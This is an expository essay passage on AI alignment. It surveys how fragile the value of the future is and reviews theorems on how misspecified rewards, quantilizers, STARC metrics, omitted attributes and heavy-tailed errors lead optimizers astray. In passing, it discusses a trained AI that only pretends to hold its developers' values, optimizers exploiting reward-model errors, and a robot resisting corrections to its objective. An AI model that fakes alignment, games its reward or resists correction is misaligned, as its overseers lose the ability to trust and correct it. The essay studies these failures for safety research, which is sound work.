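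One possible flaw in a future society is that it is too small. If more good lives make the world better, a society that stays in one solar system misses nearly all the good lives that billions of galaxies could support. A society might also handle digital minds badly. Humans might own them like software and give them much worse lives than they could have had. If humans let them vote instead, digital minds might soon outnumber everybody else and steer society away from anything distinctively human. People might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. They might fill the universe with blissful minds that have no friends and know nothing, which would be nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter. But if only experience matters, a society that devotes itself to friendship and knowledge wastes resources that could have supported bliss.

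Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option. They add that flaws this serious have been common in history. Slavery and the subjugation of women often seemed acceptable at the time, even to their victims, and today farmers keep tens of billions of animals in misery.

However, the list draws on several moral views, and someone with a single consistent view would probably count far fewer ways to fail. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether bliss without friends would be a disaster or an ideal. Someone who cares only about total happiness would need the right number of minds with the right experiences, but would lose nothing if the minds were all alike.

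In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 1/2ᴺ, so it halves with every factor added. A future can score well on nearly every factor and still have little value. In one of their examples, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 and a product of 0.021.

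With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. The 99.99th percentile is 0.64, and only about one future in 160 is worth at least half of that. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give 0.48 for the best feasible future, because they use the 99.9th percentile in this example. About one future in 65 is worth half of that.)

Much of this scarcity comes from the assumption that the factors are independent. Moorhouse noted in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary the two posted in 2025, that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor on average. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and 13% of futures would be mostly great. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably also think carefully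 about population ethics.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who studies the long-term future, pointed out that if value is the product of a great many factors, fixing one still leaves a terrible result, perhaps a billionth of the optimum instead of a ten-billionth. He would rather protect worlds where value is not fragile and things are on course to go well from disruption, because far more is at stake in them. MacAskill agreed that this would be true with 100 factors but not necessarily with five. He added that people could also look for cases where society has got every factor right but one.

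### Fussy and easygoing views

In their other argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill go through kinds of moral view more systematically. They call a view *fussy* if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and *easygoing* if many do. As a rough test, a view is fussy if fewer than 1% of futures are mostly great on that view, assuming humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome.

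They start with *unbounded* views, which put no limit on how good the world could be. They think the most plausible of these are *linear*, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness hold a linear view. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view a perfect civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

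Filling every galaxy would probably not be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the best use of matter and energy produces far more value than almost any other use. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. But if the best use is even slightly more than twice as good as an ordinary happy civilization, a universe full of ordinary happy civilizations scores less than 0.5. A linear view is fussy even though it simply adds up value across regions of space, because a civilization can repeat the same shortfall in every region.

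On linear views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This strange implication is one reason to prefer a *bounded* view, on which value can never exceed some limit. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilizations, humanity's contribution is so small that each extra bit counts about as much as the last. Similarly, a second £10 note is about as useful to a billionaire as the first. Such a view is linear in practice, and therefore fussy.

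The remaining bounded views apply the limit only to the difference humanity makes. Suppose *x* star systems full of good lives are worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ. One system is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, and no number of them is worth more than 1. Now suppose humanity settles 10²² star systems, and one of them is as bad as a good one is good.

One way to score this civilization is to apply the limit to the goods and the bads separately and then add the results. The goods come to almost exactly 1 and the bads to −0.5, so the total is just under 0.5. One bad star in 10²² is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. That share of the world's wealth today, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. If bads weigh more than goods, or have no limit, an even smaller share of bad stars is enough.

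The other way is to subtract the bads from the goods first and then apply the limit. This view is easygoing, because even if one star in ten were bad, the balance would be enormous and the future would score almost 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the main kind of view that avoids fussiness, but they find it implausible. If the goods and bads of a million galaxies exactly cancel out, the future scores 0, the same as extinction, yet adding one pleasant star system raises the score to 0.5. And if bads have no limit, even a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so extinction may be preferable on this view.

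One reader proposed multiplying people's average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, so that one more happy star system would barely change the result. MacAskill replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had suggested something similar, and that it avoids the sudden jump but still has other problems, including the one about extinction.

Their survey of views is careful, but the conclusion depends on a judgement about which implications are hardest to accept. Someone who finds it absurd to give up a guaranteed utopia for a 0.001% chance of something better could reasonably accept the odd implications of an easygoing view.

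### A low score and an excellent world

In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Intuitively, they strongly prefer the guarantee, which implies that the common-sense utopia is more than a tenth as good as the best possible future, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken. One reason they give for distrusting such intuitions is that people tend to imagine that the next improvement will give them nearly everything they want, and then find much more to want once they have it.

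Even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, a future can fall far short of the best and still be wonderful, as Katja Grace points out. The common-sense utopia is an example. It has about as many people alive at once as have ever lived, yet on a linear view it is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future. Yudkowsky warns about futures that contain nothing people would want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't show that small errors lead to such futures.

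The yardstick also affects what someone should think if they are unsure which moral view is correct. In one example, a person gives equal credence to three views: a linear view, on which the common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, and two bounded views, on which it scores 0.8. The average is 0.53, so the common-sense utopia counts as mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone who averaged in this way would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight, which seems absurd. The methods they find more plausible give linear views more influence.

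But those methods lead to different choices. Suppose a cautious plan offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. A bold plan offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The simple average strongly favours the cautious plan. Equalising how much the scores vary on each view slightly favours the cautious plan, while comparing the views in pairs strongly favours the bold one. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw a firm conclusion from this, and there is little reason to draw one.

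### When a near miss is worse than a wide one

Every factor in Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model is positive, so no future in that model can have negative value. In a model where one factor is negative, getting the others right makes the future worse. Suppose the value of the future is the number of minds multiplied by their average welfare. A paperclip maximizer that creates hardly any minds produces a future with a value near zero, but an AI that creates as many minds as people would want, and makes them slightly miserable on average, does enormous harm.

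Brian Tomasik makes an argument of this kind on his website, Reducing Suffering. He thinks many AIs with nearly human values could cause much more suffering than a paperclip maximizer, because they would create more creatures of the kind that people sympathise with. In his more realistic example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds. The AI's concept of happiness is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety.

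His extreme example is an AI that has human values with the sign reversed, so the more accurately it copies those values, the worse the result. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2016, when hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A campaign aide replied that the message was "legitimate" and told him to change his password. The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His nearly correct reply let the hackers in, whereas gibberish would have done no harm.

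Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show that even a tiny chance of such a reversal could matter. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the opposite goal creates the maximum. If the chance of a reversal is more than one in a million, making the AI care about suffering does more harm than good on average.

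The result depends heavily on caring only about suffering. Suppose someone thinks the best possible future is as good as the worst is bad, and that the default future is close to neutral. For them, building the AI is a bad bet only if a reversal is more likely than success. Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern about suffering is harmful overall. He thinks it would probably be good if more people had this concern, but is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI's goals.

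The comparison with alien values also assumes that an alien AI would create few minds that can suffer. Tomasik himself doubts this, because a paperclip maximizer, like the indifferent AI that worried Christiano's readers, might create minds in agony if they were useful to it. An AI with nearly human values might know to avoid the worst kinds of pain, or might misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created very few conscious minds. So he thinks it isn't obvious that near misses are worse overall. But he suspects that a sign reversal could be bad enough to outweigh the other possibilities even if it is very unlikely.

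Harm can also arise without such a precise accident. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) considers an AI that has nearly human goals but doesn't care about unfamiliar minds, such as suffering programs or animals in simulations of the past. It also considers an AI built by people who want to punish their enemies, and one that maximizes happiness minus suffering. This last AI would prefer to avoid suffering, but might tolerate a lot of it during construction if a delay would mean losing even more happiness.

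If Tomasik is right about near misses, research on giving AI human values could at first make things worse. Without any such research, an AI's values wouldn't be close enough to human values to be a near miss, and with perfect research, they would match. The risk of a near miss is highest somewhere in between. This argument leaves out every other risk, as well as the good that a successful AI would do, so it doesn't show that people should do less of the research. Tomasik would rather have more research aimed specifically at preventing near misses.

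Even an AI that copied our current values exactly might not be safe. Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that aligning powerful AI with society's current values could preserve society's moral blind spots and even make them permanent. If people would condemn factory farming after enough reflection, then an AI that copied the values they act on now would have slightly wrong values, and billions of animals would suffer as a result.

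## When a small error in an objective causes a large loss

If an AI system's objective is slightly wrong, the result may be slightly worse than people wanted, or it may be worthless. Several theorems give conditions for each outcome, and these depend more on where the error lies than on its average size.

### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose a system earns a reward at every step, and the proxy reward never differs from the true reward by more than *ε*, whatever the system does. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by *γᵗ*, where the *discount factor* *γ* is between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. Let *J(p)* be the expected total of the discounted true rewards under policy *p*, and *Ĵ(p)* the same total for the proxy rewards. For any policy, the two totals differ by at most *ε + γε + γ²ε + …*, which equals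 *ε*/(1 − *γ*).

Let *a* be the policy with the highest true total and *b* the policy with the highest proxy total. Then

*J(a) ≤ Ĵ(a) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(b) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(b) + 2ε/(1 − γ)*

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy total than *b*. The total loss from following the proxy is therefore at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*), or 2*ε* per step. If *ε* is 0.01 and *γ* is 0.99, the total loss is at most 2, which is small compared with the highest possible total of 100 when true rewards are between 0 and 1.

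No better bound is possible without further assumptions. If the proxy understates an option worth 0.52 by 0.01 and overstates another worth 0.50 by 0.01, both score 0.51. The system might then choose the worse one and lose 0.02.

The bound holds however powerful the system is and however many parts the value system has. But the proxy has to be accurate about every outcome the system could bring about, including ones nobody has thought of. The error also has to be small compared with the differences in value between those outcomes. On the linear view that gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia a score of 0.0001, an error of 0.01 could lead an AI to choose extinction even if that utopia were the best future it could reach.

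### One bad outcome in a million

An objective can have a tiny average error and still lead an optimizer to a worthless outcome. Suppose a million possible outcomes have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a proxy scores all of them correctly except for one worthless outcome, which it scores at 2. The average error is two millionths, and the correlation between the proxy and the true values is about 0.99998. Someone who checked a thousand outcomes at random would have a one in a thousand chance of finding the mistake. But an optimizer that maximizes the proxy will pick the worthless outcome, because nothing else scores above 1.

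A quantilizer that draws at random from the top-scoring 1% does much better. That group contains 10,000 outcomes, so the quantilizer picks the worthless one once in 10,000 draws on average. The others are all worth about 0.99 or more, and the average draw is worth about 0.995, half a percent less than the best possible value.

Jessica Taylor developed quantilizers at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post announcing her work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a set of actions with known probabilities, such as trades made by human professionals. If it draws from the top 1% of these actions, none becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so the expected hidden cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. Suppose an ordinary trade has one chance in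 a billion of starting a crash that costs £100 billion. Its expected hidden cost is £100, and the quantilizer's is at most £10,000.

According to *when to use quantilization*, an online essay on Taylor's results, she also proved that no strategy can score higher on the proxy than quantilizing while keeping every action below the same multiple of its original probability.

MIRI discusses limits to the approach, including repeated decisions and the choice of base distribution. If a quantilizer makes five decisions, drawing from the top 1% each time, some sequences of five actions can become ten billion times as likely as they were under the base distribution. The base distribution must also contain actions that are both good and reasonably safe. A quantilizer based on human trades will rarely discover anything that human traders wouldn't do, and there is no particular reason to expect one based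 on random computer commands to be safe. The guarantee also covers hidden harms but not hidden benefits, so if human traders do some good that the proxy doesn't measure, the quantilizer may stop doing it altogether.

### Low error on familiar data

Developers usually know only a reward model's average error on test examples of the same kind as its training examples. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that such a test shows only that the reward is accurate on that kind of data, and a system that optimizes the reward will move away from that data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes optimizing against a learned reward as a shift in the data.

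The arithmetic for quantilizers also bounds the loss here. Suppose a learned reward is wrong by *δ* on average over the data. If a policy makes no outcome more than *C* times as likely as it was in the data, the learned reward's average error under that policy is at most *Cδ*. By the same argument as for the 2*ε* bound, among policies within this limit, the best one for the learned reward gets at most 2*Cδ* less true reward than the best one for the true reward.

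In the example with a million outcomes, *δ* is two millionths. The quantilizer has a *C* of 100, so its average error is at most 0.0002. The maximizer turns a one-in-a-million outcome into a certainty, so its *C* is a million and its average error can be as large as 2. If a system can do something that never appears in the data, *C* has no limit, and a low training error does not limit the loss.

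### Distances that do limit the loss

The size of the numerical difference between two reward functions can be misleading in both directions. If somebody multiplies every reward by 1,000, all the numbers change but the best policy stays the same. On the other hand, a reward function whose values all lie between −0.001 and 0.001 never differs from its own negative by more than 0.002, yet a system that follows the negative will seek the worst outcomes instead of the best. (The 2*ε* bound still holds, but it allows a loss of 0.004 per step when only 0.002 is at stake.)

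Skalse and colleagues therefore developed a family of distance measures called STARC metrics. A STARC metric first removes any differences between two reward functions that can't affect how policies compare. For example, a robot might gain reward for entering a room and lose reward for leaving it, with the right adjustment for discounting. These rewards add up to the same total whatever route the robot takes, and that total depends only on where it started, so the robot has no reason to change its behaviour. The metric then divides each reward function by a measure of its overall size and calculates the distance between the two results.

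For environments with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues proved that these distances limit the loss. If the proxy rates policy *b* at least as highly as policy *a*, then

*J(a) − J(b) ≤ K × (J_max − J_min) × d*

where *d* is the STARC distance between the true and proxy rewards, *J_max* and *J_min* are the true totals of the best and worst policies, and *K* is a constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. If *K* is 3 and *d* is 0.01, for instance, switching to a policy that the proxy prefers can lose at most 3% of the difference between the best and worst policies.

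The converse also holds. When *d* is large, there is always some pair of policies for which following the proxy causes a loss proportional to *d*. Any other distance measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. But the converse is about the worst pair of policies, and a real system may never have to choose between those two.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) interprets one STARC metric, which measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Reward functions at a distance near 0 rank policies in almost the same order, and those at a distance near 1 rank them in almost the opposite order. Nearly all pairs lie in between, where the two rankings have little relation to each other.

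Skalse and colleagues also tested how well different measures predict losses in small random environments, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions. One STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two older measures. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, the estimated distances were less reliable. Two reward functions that should have been at distance 0 had an estimated distance of about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for a reward function and its negative. The estimates still ranked the reward functions in the expected order.

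Calculating any of these distances requires the true reward function. In a test environment, researchers have it because they wrote it, but nobody has a complete reward function for human values. Researchers can therefore use STARC to help find out which learning methods tend to work, but not to measure how close a particular AI system has come to what people want.

### Errors near a smooth peak

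In John Wentworth's toy model of a smooth peak in utility, a one-unit shift reduces utility far more in a steeply curved direction than in a flat one. But an error in the objective doesn't produce the same shift in every direction, so the loss can be greater in the flat direction.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it adds a small false slope *g* in one direction. A homeowner who slightly overvalues warmth, for example, might tell her heating system that every extra degree is worth a little more than it is. If the curvature in that direction has size *c*, the highest point of the proxy lies where the false slope and the true curvature balance, at

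*x = g/c*

and the loss of true utility there is

*½ c x² = g²/(2c)*

With *g* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.01, the system moves 10 units from the best state and loses 0.5. With *c* at 100, it moves only a thousandth of a unit and loses 0.00005. The steep direction is much safer here because the proxy still includes the steep penalty for moving away from the best state. The heating system won't make a room much too hot for somebody who is very sensitive to heat, provided its objective includes that sensitivity.

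Halving the false slope reduces the loss to a quarter, so near a smooth peak the loss shrinks faster than the error. This calculation fails if the proxy has a higher peak somewhere else, as in the example with a million outcomes, because a thorough search will find that peak. It also fails if the proxy leaves out the curvature in some direction. Even a slight slope will then carry the system in that direction until something else stops it.

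### Leaving an attribute out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when an objective omits some of what a person cares about. In their model, a person always wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps increasing its score on that objective for as long as it can.

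Their main example is a platform that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but gives the system only two of these to optimize. True utility rises at first and later falls below where it started, whichever two the designer picks.

A version with two attributes shows why. Let *r* be revenue, which starts at 0, and *w* be users' well-being. The designer values them equally, so true utility is *r + w*. Each extra unit of revenue requires more intrusive methods than the last, and the most well-being the platform can provide is

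*w = 10 − r²/10*

The system's objective contains only revenue.

| Revenue | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 100 | −990 | −890 |

Negative well-being means that users would be better off without the platform. The proxy works well up to a revenue of 5. Someone who tested it only in that range would find that utility always rose with revenue, and might conclude that revenue was a good objective.

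Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits will be at its lowest possible level. The loss depends on how low that level is. If well-being couldn't fall below 0, the system would stop at a revenue of 10, with the same utility as at the start. If well-being could fall to −30, the system would stop at a utility of −10.

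Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It assumes that for any level of utility, however low, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Then for any objective that omits at least one attribute, utility eventually falls below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whether the objective covers 99 attributes out of 100 or only one.

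The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It fails, for example, if each unit of revenue always reduces well-being by half a unit. Utility is then 10 + *r*/2, which grows forever, and the designer would be happy for the system to continue. The loss arises because trade-offs that are worthwhile at first stop being worthwhile, either because people care less about each additional unit of revenue or because each additional unit reduces well-being by more.

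This result is the closest mathematical counterpart to Yudkowsky's claim that leaving out one thing can ruin the future. But the model assumes that providing more of any attribute always uses up resources. A real platform may lose revenue if miserable users leave, so a system that maximizes revenue may have a reason to protect their well-being, up to a point. The theorem applies to attributes that are of no use to the system or that use more resources than they bring in. How many human values are like that depends on the system's abilities, since a system that can do without people has less reason to protect their well-being.

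Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest remedies, further assuming that utility and the resource limit are smooth and have diminishing or constant returns. The simplest is to keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Suppose the platform begins with no revenue and a well-being of 5, so it isn't yet using all its resources. If the system holds well-being at 5, it can raise revenue to about 7.1, which increases true utility from 5 to 12.1, close to the maximum of 12.5. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to be hard for the system to reliably avoid affecting a large number of things that nobody has listed.

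Another remedy is for the person to update the objective regularly. This helps little if the robot may behave in any way that increases its score, because it could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the person reacts. In the worst case, the person does best by switching it off immediately. Updating works better if the robot never wastes resources, so that it reduces well-being only when increasing its score requires it. The person can then put into the objective whichever attributes currently give the most utility per unit of resources. In the example, that is revenue until it reaches 5, after which the person should stop the system or tell it to protect well-being. Utility rises throughout, provided the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

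These two remedies guarantee an improvement but not the best result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining them does reach the best state. At each stage, the person tells the robot to trade off the attribute that currently gives the most utility per unit of resources against the one that gives the least, and to keep everything else fixed. The person must still know which attributes matter most at that moment, and the robot must not resist the updates.

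### Errors with heavy tails

The errors discussed so far involve something specific, such as one bad outcome or one missing attribute. Suppose instead that each outcome's proxy score is its true value plus a random error. If a system selects only outcomes with extremely high scores, their true value will depend on how often extreme errors occur.

If errors follow a bell curve, the chance of an extreme error falls very quickly as its size increases. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay, notes that among results at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are five or more above it. With a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the chance that an error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³, 51% of errors above 4 are also above 5.

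This affects what a very high score probably means. Suppose a score of 8 could be made up of a true value of 4 and an error of 4, or a true value of 0 and an error of 8. If the true value and the error both follow standard bell curves, the even split is about nine million times as likely. If the error instead has the heavy tail just described, the combination with a true value of 0 is about 190 times as likely. So a high score is good evidence of quality when both follow bell curves, but mostly evidence of a large error when the error has a heavy tail.

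El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved several results of this kind, mostly for errors that are independent of true value. When true value and error both follow bell curves, harder selection keeps improving the true value of what gets selected. If true value has an upper limit and the probability of an error declines exponentially with its size, harder selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. If the errors instead follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the average true value of what gets selected first rises and then falls back to its level without selection.

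In the power-law case, proxy and true value can become negatively correlated among the selected outcomes. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and an outcome's score is its true value plus an error. An outcome needs a score of 3 to pass, and the chance of an error larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*³. Worthless outcomes that pass have an average score of 4.5, while outcomes with a true value of 1 that pass average 4. A worthless outcome needs a larger error to pass, and with this kind of tail, raising the minimum error needed also raises the average amount by which errors exceed it.

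El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how strictly one can select before this becomes a danger. If the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.9, it may be unwise to select more strictly than the top half or so. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule applies to heavy-tailed errors. With bell curves and a correlation of 0.99, proxy and true value would still be positively correlated after far stricter selection.

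El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the problem with a simulated recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on true satisfaction, while the one that scored highest on the designers' measure scored 986, less than 2% as much. They don't present this as strong evidence about real recommender systems, but they argue that systems which change their surroundings and then respond to the changes may often produce heavy-tailed errors.

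Heavy tails don't always make selection harmful. If true value has a heavier tail than the error, an extremely high score most likely reflects extremely high quality, so hard selection works very well. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about the best use of resources, true value may have a heavy tail too. Nobody knows how its tail compares with the tail of the errors in a learned objective.

AI companies use a common method to limit such errors. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. They also penalize the language model for changing too much. The penalty depends on the *KL divergence*,

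*D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))*

where *Q(x)* is the original model's probability of giving answer *x* and *P(x)* is the new model's.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the original model gets a reward above *x* with probability 1/*x*³, for any *x* above 1. Its average reward is 1.5, and the probability of a reward above a million is one in 10¹⁸. If a new model gives an answer with a reward above a million once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises to about 16.5, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.0003. If the huge rewards come from errors, users are no better off, since nearly all the answers are the same as before.

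The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also proved a reassuring result for cases where the errors and true utility are independent and both have light tails. If true utility also has no upper limit and proxy reward varies continuously, the true utility of the best model under the penalty grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

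The error must be independent of true quality for this to hold. In one of the paper's examples, true quality follows a bell curve, and the error is zero except when quality is between −1 and 1, where it follows a wider bell curve. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality, but an extremely high score most likely comes from a mediocre answer with a large error. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the selected answers approaches 1 (the paper gives 0), whereas it would have grown without limit if the error had been independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, where errors have heavier tails for worse outcomes. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but stricter selection eventually makes the average true value fall without limit.

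In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, both now long out of date, and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails. A 2023 experiment had already found that optimizing too hard against small reward models reduces true performance, which shouldn't happen if errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors were not independent. If so, developers can't rely on light tails alone and would also have to check whether reward models make larger errors on bad answers than on good ones.

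### Diminishing returns and admitted uncertainty

All the systems above treat the proxy as certainly correct. Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that some of the resulting behaviour is not a mistake given what the system knows, and that people expect it to go badly because they know something about their values that they haven't told the system.

His example is a robot that can spend its time in a square on the left or a square on the right, and doesn't know which one its owner wants it in. Suppose it has 100 turns and thinks the left square is correct with probability 0.6. If every turn in the correct square is worth 1, always staying on the left has an expected value of 60, while splitting the time evenly has an expected value of 50. The robot should therefore spend every turn on the left, even though it will get nothing if the right square is correct.

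This changes if there are diminishing returns. Suppose *n* turns in the correct square are worth √*n*. Staying on the left now has an expected value of 6, but spending 69 turns on the left and 31 on the right has an expected value of about 7.2, the maximum. With this split, the robot achieves 83% of the best possible value if left was correct and about 56% if right was correct. It will divide its turns this way if it takes into account diminishing returns and the chance that it is wrong, without any special caution.

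Diminishing returns were part of the problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, because they made each further sacrifice of well-being for revenue a worse trade. But the robot in that example gave no weight to the possibility that well-being mattered. If a robot gives that possibility serious weight, diminishing returns are a reason for it to protect well-being.

How well people are protected depends on how much probability the robot gives to the correct square. If it gives that square only 1%, and can divide its time as finely as it likes, it will spend about a hundredth of a turn there and achieve about 1% of the possible value. *When Goodharting Is Optimal* lists several reasons to expect a bad result, including that the true reward function seems unlikely to the AI. Another is that the true reward may be hard to increase, so an AI might neglect it in favour of a wrong candidate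 that offers quicker gains.

Armstrong makes a related point in *All I know is Goodhart*. Suppose a factory's proxy objective is the number of pieces of metal it produces, but its owner wants usable nails. Another possible goal is twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails. The proxy is halfway between these two goals, so an AI that thought them equally likely would be right to maximize the proxy. People object to this because they know nobody wants the second goal. Their expectation that the proxy will go wrong is therefore information about what they want, which they can give to the AI.

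Telling an AI that it may be wrong about its objective is easier than making sure that its list of possible objectives includes the right one. If the list omits well-being, the AI may ignore well-being however uncertain it is about the objectives on the list. But uncertainty can still help when people describe the possible objectives imprecisely, as long as the AI gives some weight to an objective close to the right one.

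### Conditions under which small errors stay small

For each kind of error, the table gives a condition that keeps the loss small and a common way that condition fails.

| Kind of error | The loss stays small if | This fails if |
|---|---|---|
| At most *ε* at every outcome | *ε* is small compared with what is at stake | The proxy is badly wrong about even one outcome that the system can reach |
| Small on average over familiar data | The system makes no outcome much more likely than it was in the data | The system searches for rare or entirely new outcomes |
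| Small STARC distance | There are finitely many states and actions, and the constant *K* is not too large | *K* is large, or nobody knows the true reward well enough to calculate the distance |
| A false slope near a smooth peak | The proxy includes the true curvature and the system stays near the peak | The direction is nearly flat, or the proxy has a higher peak elsewhere |
| An omitted attribute | The system leaves that attribute alone, or people correct the objective in time | The attribute competes for resources and can fall very low |
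| Random error in the scores | Errors have light tails and are independent of true value | Errors have heavier tails than true value, or are larger for worse outcomes |
| Uncertainty between several objectives | Returns diminish and the system gives the true objective substantial probability | The true objective is missing from the list or seems very unlikely to the system |

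## Whether systems that learn from people still need values specified

A system that optimizes a handwritten objective may destroy well-being if the designer forgot to include it. But developers don't write a modern AI system's values by hand. They train it on a huge amount of human writing and then on examples of good behaviour, so it may learn about well-being without anybody listing it. Leaving one item off a list, as in Yudkowsky's examples, might then be the wrong error to worry about.

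### Faces without noses

Katja Grace made this argument briefly in 2019. She guessed that values a machine had learned imperfectly from data would be much closer to human values than anything a person tried to write down. She compared leaving consciousness off a list of human values to forgetting to mention nostrils when describing a face. A machine trained on photographs also learns faces imperfectly, but the faces it generates usually look right.

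Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, developed the comparison between human values and human faces. Yudkowsky's examples show that value is lost when one component is set to zero. Grace found "fragile" an odd word for this, since the examples imply little about smaller changes. Human faces could be called fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look human. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. But the website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows computer-generated portraits, almost never produces a face with an obvious flaw. Grace had once seen one made of neon green goo, but she guessed that developers could make such failures very rare if they cared to.

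She suspected that in 2009 the plan had seemed closer to writing values down, and that people had remembered Yudkowsky's conclusion without reconsidering it once machines could learn values from data.

Grace calls the distance between human goals and the goals an AI learns *d*, and argues that *d* doesn't have to be zero. People's values probably differ somewhat even after any amount of reflection, so human values occupy a region rather than a point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, you could expect the future it brought about to be no worse for you than one determined by some other person. Around this region is a larger one, containing values whose holders society can keep in line with incentives, as it does most of the time with particularly evil people. Grace expects the larger region to shrink as those holding the values become more capable.

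Grace names two things that could make *d* large. First, a finite number of examples never determines the right function exactly. More data helps, and people also learn many of their values from a finite number of examples, so the resulting errors may be about as large as the differences between people. Second, training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want. Its real aims could be almost anything, however good the data were. Her optimism about *d* depends on developers avoiding this second problem.

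Grace also said that she didn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little more about satisfaction relative to joy, and she doubted that either would be a moral disaster. The proxy that misjudges one outcome in a million has a different kind of error. That error would be disastrous in a maximizer, though nobody who talked to the system would notice anything odd. Whether Grace is right therefore depends partly on whether learned values contain such errors and whether anything searches for the outcomes they misjudge.

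### Typical faces and the highest-scoring image

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, objected in a reply to Grace that producing a typical face is a different task from finding the image that a model scores as most face-like. Nate Soares said more bluntly that Grace's argument wouldn't interest him until that image looked human.

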